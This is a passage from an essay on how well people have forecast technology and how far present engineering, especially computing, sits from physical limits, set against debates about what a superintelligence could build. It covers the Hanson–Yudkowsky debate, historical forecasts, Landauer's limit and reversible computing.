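Knowing the laws of physics didn't guarantee recognizing what they allowed, either. In the 1950s, Charles Townes built the maser, which does with microwaves what a laser does with light. He later recalled that Niels Bohr and John von Neumann, both experts in quantum mechanics, at first told him that it couldn't produce such a pure frequency. Von Neumann thought about it and came back within minutes to say that Townes was right. He could correct himself that quickly because he already had the necessary knowledge.

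These four machines are a small sample picked with hindsight, but three of them needed no new fundamental law, and the fourth came from nuclear physics, which physicists knew they didn't understand. In 1930 they could not say what held a nucleus together or what powered the Sun. A careful forecaster would have trusted the physics of electrons and declined to set limits on nuclear machines. Today's acknowledged gaps are mostly in places like black holes, which no workshop can use. People can therefore calculate what matter can do more reliably now than in 1930, though the table gives no reason to think they could list the machines that could be built.

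### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the use of history

In the 2008 debate, Hanson proposed the rule "test near, apply far" for using the past. He argued that new theories about the distant future are easy to invent, and that only cases people know well can show whether a theory is sound. His example was prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. He said that someone who doubts these markets work should check them on topics with many similar forecasts over a short time before asking about distant ones.

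Hanson preferred ideas from the study of economic growth, which hundreds of researchers had checked against data. He used them to identify four past jumps in growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and suggested that after the next one the economy might double every week to every month. He also offered the engineer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart's team set out to build tools that would help them build better tools, and in 1968 they demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. If so, a brilliant designer working alone would have the same problem.

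Yudkowsky asked which ideas, tested only on events before humans existed, would have predicted what humans went on to do. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict this well. He also estimated a chance of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth jumps would not continue.

Yudkowsky also argued that the past usually fits several theories. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. This fits theories in which chips improve with the passing of time, with spending on factories, or with the amount of thinking that researchers do. These theories all fit the past but give different predictions for what happens when the researchers are themselves computers that get faster with each new chip, and estimates such as a century of progress in a decade depend on which theory is right. Hanson pointed to his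 own growth model, which included machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that the workers in it became cheaper over time but never faster than humans.

The dispute continued long after 2008. *Vet Abstractions*, a later post on Hanson's blog, says his main criticism of discussions of AI risk is that they use untested ideas. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* questions how anyone can know when a trend applies. Nobody would use past economic growth rates to decide whether a 100-megaton bomb could kill everyone, but only because they already understand what bombs do. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Yudkowsky's comparisons, because historical evidence can't confirm the assumption that a superintelligence stands to people as the 20th century stood to the 10th.

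The disagreement is smaller for engineering than for economic growth. The laws of physics have passed more tests than any theory of innovation, so Hanson's rule favours relying on them. Yudkowsky likewise allowed that people can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before when they can predict each part precisely, as with the path of the first Moon rocket. Both approaches therefore support calculating the limit of what a machine could do, but they differ on how fast anyone would reach that limit.

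Hanson (2022) wrote in *Foom update* that people in the year 1000 could do little useful thinking about how to control cars or international courts, because such plans depend on details. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that it was too early to put a lot of effort into AI risk, since people would know more later. Yudkowsky also assumes that people know little in advance, but concludes that waiting is dangerous. Hanson's advice works only if the first examples of the technology arrive while people still have time to study them.

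## How well people have forecast technology

Many published forecasts of technology are now old enough to check. In his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected some of the worst and sorted them into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, a forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't see, or won't accept, what follows from them. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. A blog reposted the two chapters on these failures in 2017 as *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* and *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future*.

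### Comte, Newcomb and Rutherford

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in *Cours de philosophie positive* that people would never be able to study the chemical composition of the stars. He reasoned that sight is the only sense that reaches them, so astronomers could learn their shapes, distances, sizes and movements, but nothing that required any other kind of examination.

Comte was more careful than his reputation suggests. He thought it rash to set exact limits on knowledge, and he advised suspending judgement when it was unclear whether looking would be enough to answer a question. He also expected astronomers to measure the distances to some stars before long, which Friedrich Bessel did three years later. Comte was right that astronomers could only look at the stars, but he underestimated how much light can reveal. By 1815 Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped hundreds of dark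 lines in the Sun's spectrum. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element has its own pattern of lines, so an astronomer could identify the elements in a star from its light. The foreword to a later edition of *Le Ciel*, a French book on astronomy, describes this method as making it possible to study questions that had been out of reach.

Simon Newcomb, the American astronomer famous for having "proved" that aeroplanes were impossible, made a narrower claim in an essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He denied only that known materials, machinery and forces could carry people between continents faster than any bird, and he thought the 20th century might well discover forces that would. A shorter version of the essay had appeared on 22 October 1903, according to Today in Science History, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

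Newcomb's main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that the smallest machine would be the first to succeed, perhaps one that could carry a button around a room. The arithmetic is right, but lift also depends on speed. A wing that moves 1.41 times as fast produces twice the lift, which is enough to support the extra weight. Newcomb himself explained earlier in the same essay that a slightly tilted wing can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. A Boeing 747 carries about 100 times as much weight on each square metre of wing as the Wrights' machine did, and flies nearly 20 times as fast.

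Newcomb doubted that a machine relying on speed to stay up could ever stop without dropping out of the air, but Otto Lilienthal had already landed gliders about 2,000 times in the 1890s. Clarke calls Newcomb's doubt a failure of nerve, because the basic facts of aeronautics were in print when he wrote.

Newcomb did better with airships. He suggested that an airship at least 200 feet across and four or five times as long might travel much faster than the quickest Atlantic liner. The *Hindenburg*, 804 feet long but narrower than he proposed, did so in 1936. He was about right on what airships could do, but aeroplanes soon replaced them.

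The physicist Ernest Rutherford knew more about atomic nuclei than almost anyone alive when he dismissed atomic power in September 1933. According to the report in the journal *Nature*, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned that people who hoped for power from transforming atoms were expecting "the merest moonshine". The phrase comes from the reporter's summary of the speech, though a press cable in the Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) also has "moonshine". Rutherford had long held this opinion, as a headline in the New York Times' *Pictures Electrons Speeding in Atom* (1923) had reported his doubts about atomic power ten years earlier.

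His doubt made sense for the experiments he knew. A proton needs only about half a million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for particles) to split a lithium nucleus, and the reaction releases about 17 million. But only about one proton in a hundred million hit its target and caused a reaction. An experimenter therefore had to put in about 50 trillion electronvolts to get 17 million out, about three million times as much, and no plausible improvement in aim would have closed that gap.

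The physicist Leo Szilard later recalled that reading about the speech annoyed him into looking for a way around the problem. If a reaction set off by one neutron released two more, nobody would need to keep firing particles at the target. Fission, discovered five years later, turned out to be such a reaction. Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind. The *Nature* report also contains a prediction that the neutron would become a very powerful tool of research.

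All three men ruled out a result after considering only some of the ways to get it, which is the same error as concluding that nobody can make gold from lead because chemical reactions can't.

### Forecasts that rested on calculation

Some of the best forecasts came from people who worked out what a machine would have to do and checked whether known materials could do it. Rockets are a good example because their critics also used calculations. In 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton argued that a rocket could not reach the Moon. Clarke quotes his figures. A gram moving fast enough to escape the Earth has about 15,000 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine, which Bickerton took to be the most violent explosive, supplies less than 1,500. The figures are about right, but only the payload has to escape the Earth, and a rocket can burn many grams of fuel for each gram of payload.

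Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had worked out how many in 1903. A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards. When a rocket of mass m expels a small mass dm at exhaust speed v, its own speed rises by v × dm/m. Adding up these gains while the mass falls from m₀ at launch to m₁ when the fuel runs out gives the rocket equation:

gain in speed = v × ln(m₀/m₁)

The letters ln stand for the natural logarithm. Turned round, the equation gives the mass ratio m₀/m₁ that a journey requires:

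m₀/m₁ = e^(gain in speed / v)

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s, but a launcher needs to supply about 9.4 km/s because gravity and air resistance slow it on the way up. The table shows what this means for several propellants, using rounded exhaust speeds.

| Propellant | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio | Share of launch mass left for everything except fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 | 8.5 | 12% |
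| Kerosene and oxygen | 3.3 | 17 | 6% |
| Modern solid propellant | 2.7 | 33 | 3% |
| Gunpowder | 1.0 | 12,000 | 0.008% |

With hydrogen and oxygen, 12% of the launch mass is left for the tanks, engines and payload, which is difficult but possible. A 12-tonne gunpowder rocket would have one kilogram left for all of them. Building rockets in stages and dropping the empty ones makes better solid fuels workable, though in practice not gunpowder. Japan launched its first satellite in 1970 on a rocket that burned only solid propellant, so anyone who concluded from the gunpowder result that no solid fuel could work was wrong.

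The equation also shows how a small mistake can make a forecast badly wrong. In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a return trip to the Moon would need a million tons at take-off for each pound of payload. Clarke puts the right figure at very roughly one ton, and attributes the error to a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket used most of its fuel working against gravity. Treated as simple mass ratios, the two figures have logarithms of about 21 and 8. Campbell's assumptions were off by a factor of less than three, but the exponential turned this into a factor of a million. His calculation could show only that his own route was a bad one, whereas finding one route that works is enough to show that a machine is possible.

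In October 1945 Clarke himself published a proposal for relaying radio and television by satellite. A satellite further from the Earth takes longer to go round, and at one particular distance it takes exactly as long as the Earth takes to turn. Above the equator it then appears to hang still, so an aerial on the ground can point at it permanently. The distance r from the centre of the Earth follows from Newton's law of gravity:

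r³ = GMT²/(4π²)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Earth and T is the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars, 86,164 seconds. The result is 42,164 km from the Earth's center, which is about 35,800 km above the ground. At that height a satellite has a line of sight to everywhere within 81° of the point directly below it, so three satellites spaced 120° apart cover everything except the regions around the poles.

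Epoch AI notes that the first geostationary satellite reached its position in 1964, about 19 years after Clarke's article. In a letter earlier in 1945, Clarke had guessed that such satellites were perhaps half a century away. He also pictured them as crewed stations, at a time when radio equipment still used valves, which burn out and need replacing. The transistor was not invented until 1947.

The third well-known success is Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on miniaturisation, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". Feynman estimated that all the books in the world contained about 10¹⁵ bits of information. He said that, at 100 atoms per bit, this information would fit into a cube 1/200 of an inch (0.127 mm) wide. He knew 100 atoms would be enough because DNA uses only about 50 per bit. His arithmetic is right, since 10¹⁵ bits would need 10¹⁷ atoms, and that many atoms of an ordinary solid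 fill a cube a little over a tenth of a millimetre wide.

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare Feynman's cube with the storage element of a two-terabyte microSD card. They describe the element as 0.6 mm per side and say it holds 17.6 trillion bits, 1/57 of Feynman's total. They say he came "within three orders of magnitude" of what engineers later achieved, but their figures imply a gap of nearly four. A cube 0.6 mm wide has about 105 times the volume of Feynman's and holds 1/57 as many bits, so his cube stores about 6,000 times as many bits per unit volume.

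The actual gap is probably larger. A microSD card measures 15 mm by 11 mm, and the memory chips take up a good part of it, so 0.6 mm is more plausibly the thickness of the stack than its width. If the chips fill about 50 cubic millimetres, Feynman's cube is more than a million times as dense. The lecture was therefore a poor forecast of what people could buy 65 years later, though this doesn't refute Feynman, who was describing what physics allows. In 2016 researchers in Delft stored a kilobyte by moving individual chlorine atoms on a copper surface, which is denser than he required, at least in a single layer.

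Feynman also offered two prizes of $1,000, one for an electric motor that would fit in a cube 1/64 of an inch wide and one for reproducing a page of a book at 1/25,000 scale. He didn't expect to wait long for a winner of either. William McLellan built the motor within a year, using tweezers and a microscope. Nobody claimed the other prize until 1985.

### Larger samples

Someone could easily reach any conclusion by picking other cases. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples of successful forecasting to illustrate its point, and that the record might look much worse if people could see all the failures. In 1974, for instance, the physicist Gerard O'Neill published a design for space colonies, with careful calculations of their size, spin and materials, and gave 1988 as the earliest date for one with 10,000 inhabitants. Nobody has built such a colony, although the physics may well be sound.

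Famous failed forecasts are also a selected sample. A prediction that something will never happen can be proved wrong but not right, so the list of such predictions that have failed can only grow. This weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that skeptics, though often right that a technology is further off than enthusiasts think, have tended to be wrong when they say it will never exist.

A fairer test scores every forecast on a complete list. Richard Albright (2002) did this with "one hundred technical innovations very likely in the last third of the twentieth century", a list published in 1967 by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. It includes pocket phones and cheap worldwide communication, but also programmed dreams, human hibernation and artificial moons to light large areas at night. A panel judged whether each innovation had arrived by 2000. Fewer than half had, a poor result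 for innovations that Kahn and Wiener called very likely. But in computing and communications, about 80% of the forecasts were right. Albright attributed this to the long, steady fall in the cost of electronics, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

Two later studies found a similar difference between fields. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) took forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and had experts grade how far each had come true. The grades were high overall, but much higher for technologies that gather and process information than for those meant to have physical effects. Fye and colleagues (2013) took roughly 300 technology forecasts from many sources and checked whether each event had happened and how close it came to the predicted date. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest. Experts were best at predicting whether something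 would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. Forecasts for the distant future were less accurate, and the predicted dates were about as likely to be too late as too early.

In 2022, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research scored several hundred predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke each got a little under half of their unambiguous predictions right, and Heinlein got a smaller share right. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, concluded that the record of futurists looked fine. Epoch AI likewise writes that the record "really doesn't look so bad".

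The software engineer Dan Luu disagreed in an essay the same year. He graded the predictions of a group of well-known futurists and found most of them nearly always wrong. He judged about 7% of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions correct. He also thought the three novelists' scores were too generous, because the graders had credited vague statements. The people who did well in his sample knew a subject in detail and made narrow predictions about it. Those who did badly tended to rely on a single idea, such as exponential progress, to predict everything.

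Scores depend heavily on who marks the predictions. Kurzweil reviewed his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong accepted about 42% of his predictions for the same year. A hit rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. A 45% hit rate would be poor for predicting coin tosses but excellent for naming inventions 50 years ahead, and most of these lists are somewhere between the two in difficulty.

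Three studies, with different forecasts and different judges, found that forecasters did better in computing than with technologies meant to have physical effects, so this difference is more reliable than any single percentage. It is a problem for anyone trying to predict what a superintelligence could build, because most of the machines in dispute, such as self-copying factories and fast spacecraft, are meant to have physical effects. The good results in computing also owe a lot to a trend that had already lasted for years, and no such trend exists for a technology that nobody has built.

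### Dates and uses

Forecasters who correctly saw that a machine was possible often got the date wrong, predicting it too early or too late. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket would not exist for a very long time. The Soviet Union tested a missile with a longer range 12 years later. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had calculated a few months before Bush spoke that such a rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel. The date depended on what a government was prepared to pay for. Arthur C. Clarke agrees with Cherwell's arithmetic, but says that the Americans and the Soviets faced the same numbers and only the Soviets decided to build a rocket of about 200 tons.

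Clarke concluded that anything theoretically possible will be achieved if people want it enough. This claim is hard to test, because its defenders can always explain a machine that was never built by saying that people didn't want it enough.

It can be harder still to foresee what people will do with a machine. In a magazine article from about 1970, Clarke recounts that the chief engineer of the British post office said Britain didn't need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer understood what the telephone did but saw it only as a replacement for messengers. Early critics of the motor car pointed out that there were no roads outside the cities, and didn't imagine that people would build them. Newcomb suggested that new inventions are also hard to foresee. A wise person in 1800, asked to imagine the next century's wonders, would probably have named flying machines,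 but not the railway, telegraph or telephone.

People sometimes foresee how a technology will be used. Clarke (1962), in *Foreseeing the Future*, predicted electronic mail, working from home and cheap long-distance calls. He was less successful in the article from about 1970. He correctly expected homes to have a screen with a keyboard and camera for exchanging information with anyone, but his estimate of ten years was far too short. He also expected intelligent chimpanzees to work as servants, and thought that better communications would doom the city. The device was easier to predict than its effect on where people would live. Clarke added that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by 2001, and that once they did, "all bets are off".

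### Forecasts about AI

Others besides Clarke also expected such machines too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found no clear difference between experts' predictions and other people's. More than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years after they were made.

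More recent forecasters have instead underestimated progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned paid forecasts of how well AI systems would do on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The median forecast was that the best system would solve about 13% of the problems by June 2022, but it solved about 50%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) made forecasts about several kinds of technology. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the AI specialists an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from two companies reached it in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average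 probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, though the specialists did so by less. On some physical technologies, such as cheap hydrogen made with clean electricity, the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic.

These forecasts are about test scores over a few years, so they provide little evidence about the machines a superintelligence might build. They are relevant to when such a system could exist, and they give reason to doubt that a good forecaster's cautious estimate is a safe one.

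### Applying the record to a superintelligence

People who know this history still draw opposite conclusions from it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide them into transformationalists, who think that AI will profoundly change society, and skeptics. They argue that the camps differ less over technical facts than over three questions: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and people could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology will keep accelerating. Fisher and Severini treat the last question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, in which progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than people can overcome them and keeps accelerating if each innovation makes the next one easier.

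The same data can fit both stories for a long time. Kurzweil models technology as a whole with an exponential curve, while the physicist Theodore Modis prefers an S-curve, which starts out almost exponentially and then levels off at a ceiling L:

L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

When a logistic (S-shaped) curve has reached 1% of its ceiling, it is only 1% below a pure exponential. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below, which noisy data can easily hide. So early measurements show how fast something is growing but very little about where it will stop.

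Both kinds of curve have produced wrong forecasts. Fisher and Severini report that the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production, predicted in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005, when most Americans were already online, and expected use to level off at about 72%. It is now around 92% in the United States.

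Fisher and Severini are persuasive about grand theories of progress, where the forecast depends mostly on the choice of curve. Their argument applies less well to forecasts about a specific machine. Whether hydrogen and oxygen can put a satellite into orbit doesn't depend on a theory of progress, and Tsiolkovsky would have reached the same answer even if he had expected progress to stop the following year.

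None of these forecasters was predicting what a builder much cleverer than themselves could make. Calculations showing that a machine can work should still hold for a superintelligence, but claims that something is impossible are less likely to hold. Rutherford dismissed atomic power without foreseeing the chain reaction that Szilard thought of, and it would be even easier to overlook a method that a superintelligence could find.

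Of the lessons from past forecasts, those about dates apply least well to a superintelligent system. In the 19 years between Clarke's article and the first satellite of the kind it described, engineers invented the transistor and built large rockets, which governments had long seen little reason to fund. A faster or better thinker might have shortened some of these delays a great deal and others hardly at all, and the total doesn't show how much of the time falls into each group.

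## How far present engineering is from physical limits

Newcomb and Rutherford ruled out machines after considering only some of the ways to build them. A physical limit is a bound on performance that follows from known laws of physics and applies to any engineer, so nobody can derive one by examining a list of methods.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot discovered such a limit in 1824, for engines that turn heat into work. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives off waste heat at a lower temperature T₂ can turn into work at most this share of the heat:

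1 − T₂/T₁

Both temperatures are in kelvin, or degrees above absolute zero. An engine more efficient than Carnot's ideal engine could drive a Carnot engine in reverse, as a refrigerator. The more efficient engine would draw less heat from the hot side than the refrigerator put back, so the pair would move heat from cold to hot with no outside source of work. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, and nobody has ever seen it happen.

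The argument applies even to engines that nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't depend on pistons, steam or turbine blades. A superintelligence could still raise the temperature of the heat, or avoid heat altogether, as a fuel cell does by getting electricity directly from fuel. But it could not build a heat engine more efficient than the formula allows at given temperatures unless the second law is wrong.

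### The least energy needed to erase a bit

Computers have a similar limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information (a single 0 or 1).

Picture the bit as one gas molecule in a box at temperature T. If the molecule is in the left half, the bit is 0, and if it is in the right half, the bit is 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule into the left half wherever it started. An experimenter could take out the partition and slowly push the molecule leftwards with a piston. The pressure of a single molecule in a volume V is kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Halving the volume therefore takes

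work = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2

The molecule ends up at the same temperature, so all of this energy passes into the surroundings as heat.

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on boxes. The laws of motion never merge two states of the world into one. If a device turns both 0 and 1 into 0, the difference between them must still exist somewhere. If it is in another part of the memory, the computer has only moved the bit. Otherwise it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

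At 300 K, roughly room temperature, kT ln 2 is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

*Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) cites two experimental tests of Landauer's principle. In 2012 Eric Lutz and colleagues used a laser to hold a tiny glass bead in one of two positions, and found that the average heat from erasing its position fell towards the theoretical minimum of kT ln 2 as they erased it more slowly. In 2014 John Bechhoefer's group measured 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, close to the theoretical value of 0.69 kT. Each erasure took many seconds, so these experiments don't show that a fast computer could come as close.

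Cooling a computer on a warm planet does not lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. The erasure itself takes a hundredth as much energy at 3 K as at 300 K, but a refrigerator must then pump the heat it releases out to the warm surroundings. By Carnot's formula, even an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, which brings the total back to the 300 K figure. Cooling reduces the total only where the surroundings are also cold, as in deep space.

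### How many operations a joule could buy

To convert a limit on bit erasures into a limit on arithmetic, we need to know how many bits an addition or multiplication erases. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a quick estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it erases 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. It estimates that chips of early 2025 perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below the limit.

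Newer chips have hardly changed this. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin processors performs 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. The figure for 4-bit operations is 1.4 × 10¹³ per joule. These are peak rates that real programs rarely reach, though the 100 megawatts presumably includes cooling and networking.

Forethought's limit is probably too high for any computer that works the way present ones do. An ordinary chip multiplies with many small gates, most of which discard information. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a circuit for multiplying two 4-bit whole numbers with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so three of the four possible inputs give the same output, and with random inputs the gate loses about 1.2 bits per operation.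 If every gate erases what its output doesn't preserve, the AND gates alone lose about 19 bits per multiplication.

Ho and colleagues were estimating a nearer limit, for the technology in nearly all present chips. They identify two main costs. A transistor has to use perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum so that random thermal motion doesn't flip its bits, and each 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 transistors to switch. The chip also has to charge the wires between them:

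energy = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × voltage²

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a range, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and calculated the efficiency for values drawn at random from those ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They estimate that this is about 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100 chip, with a standard deviation of 0.7 OOMs, which gives a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. Forethought's figure of 2 OOMs for current chip technology comes from this estimate. The Rubin site's efficiency is still about 340 times lower than the estimated limit.

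A designer can avoid a limit on one technology by using another. Ho and colleagues leave out light-based and analogue computing, carbon nanotubes, and chips that store and process data in the same place.

A forecast about one technology can come true and still be a poor guide to what hardware can do. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* calculated that GPUs, the processors used for AI, would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations a second. It assumed that transistors can't shrink below about the size of a silicon atom, and it left out the special circuits for AI arithmetic. NVIDIA lists a single Rubin processor at 1.3 × 10¹⁴ by roughly this measure, which is already within the predicted range. Rubin's special circuits perform 3.5 × 10¹⁶ 4-bit operations a second, about 270 times as many.

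### Energy and software

Forethought also asks how many more chips people could run and how much better the software could get. It calls the result a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

One estimate of how much the energy available to AI could grow starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which it puts at 0.1–0.3%. That share could perhaps rise 100-fold, and solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would give AI 300,000 times as much energy, an increase of about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's light would add another 9, because only about one part in two billion of it hits the Earth.

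Reaching even the Earth-based figure would mean covering more than 40% of the planet, oceans included, with solar panels that are 25% efficient. The world uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and 3,000 times that is roughly a tenth of all the sunlight that reaches the surface. If the 3,000 refers to all energy and not just electricity, the same panels couldn't supply enough even if they covered the whole planet.

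Leaving aside energy captured in space, the largest estimate is for software. Forethought measures it in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency, so that a program that needs half as many operations counts as twice as much hardware. The estimate has two parts:

1. A person performs about 10²⁴ operations' worth of learning in a lifetime. Forethought assumes that a model called GPT-6 will take 10²⁹ to train, and that each of its operations is as useful as one of a person's. People would then learn 5 OOMs more efficiently than the model.
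2. Better software could also beat people, who spend little of their lives studying and whose brains evolved under biological constraints. Forethought takes a range of 4 to 10 OOMs for this from a related paper by Davidson and Houlden.

Together these give 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. The companion paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), gives 13 in its summary and 12 in its main text.

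GPT-6 here means a model as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, regardless of what OpenAI sells under that name. The largest training runs so far have used far fewer than 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 10 models would pass 10²⁶ operations by 2026, and outside estimates for the largest runs of 2026 are around 10²⁷. In a separate study of whether growth can continue, Epoch AI estimated that chip supply in 2030 could allow a run of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations. The table shows how the software estimate changes if training a system that matches people takes one of these numbers of operations.

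| Operations to train the system | OOMs above a human lifetime | Total room for better software | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 6 to 12 OOMs | 9 |
| 10²⁷ | 3 | 7 to 13 | 10 |
| 10²⁹ (Forethought's assumption) | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| 5 × 10³⁰ | 6.7 | 10.7 to 16.7 | 13.7 |

The more computing a system needs in training to match a person, the more room there is to make its training efficient. If a model trained with 10²⁷ operations matched the best people, engineers would already have made two of the 12 orders of magnitude of improvement. Present models learn less from each operation than people do in some respects, so the smaller figures may understate the room for improvement.

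A more serious problem is that the software estimate, unlike Landauer's limit, doesn't follow from a physical law. No known law gives the smallest number of operations a mind needs to learn engineering. The estimate of 4 to 10 OOMs is a judgement about how far brains fall short of the best possible learner, and nobody knows what that learner would be like. Software accounts for 12 of the 23 OOMs in Forethought's combined total, with 6 from chips and 5 from energy on Earth, so more than half of the total depends on this kind of judgement.

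Davidson and colleagues note that each recent jump in ability, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, took about 1,000 times as much effective compute. If that continues, 12 orders of magnitude of software improvement would give four more such jumps, but it is still unclear what a system four jumps ahead could build.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if its output is enough to determine its input.

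An AND gate fails this test, but the Toffoli gate can do the same job reversibly. It has three inputs. It passes the first two through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs. Applying the gate a second time restores the original inputs, so no information is lost.

A long calculation built from such gates would fill the memory with leftover results, and erasing them would use as much energy as the gates had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a solution. The computer finishes the calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the whole calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its starting state except for the space holding the answer. In principle this lets a computer use as little energy per operation as its designers like, but it requires extra steps and memory.

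Reversible circuits could also save energy long before chips get near Landauer's limit. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a program for converting ordinary circuits into reversible ones, puts the energy of switching in present chips about six OOMs above the limit. When an ordinary chip clears a bit, it dumps all the electrical energy that the bit was using. A chip that changes its voltages gradually can recover most of this energy. Suddenly charging a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V through a resistance R wastes ½CV². Raising the voltage steadily over a much longer time t wastes only about

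(RC/t) × CV²

Doubling the time each operation takes halves the energy it wastes. But if chips run 1,000 times slower, it takes 1,000 times as many of them to produce the same output. Transistors also leak a little current all the time, so below some speed, slowing down further loses more energy than it saves.

Vaire, a London company working on reversible computing, claimed that its components could halve the electricity that many computations need, but nobody had independently verified this when Kahn (2025) reported it in May 2025. That August, Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who works at Vaire, says it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers energy. A 30% saving is about 0.15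 orders of magnitude. It shows that the method works, but it is very weak evidence that anyone could use it to cut energy use by a factor of a million.

### The fastest possible computer

Reversible computing removes the lower limit on the energy a computer wastes, but quantum mechanics still limits how fast a computer can run with the energy it contains. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from its old one, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Each logical operation needs such a change, so the system can perform at most

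2E/πħ

operations a second. Lloyd applied this to a laptop with a mass of one kilogram and counted all of its mass as energy. By E = mc² that is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

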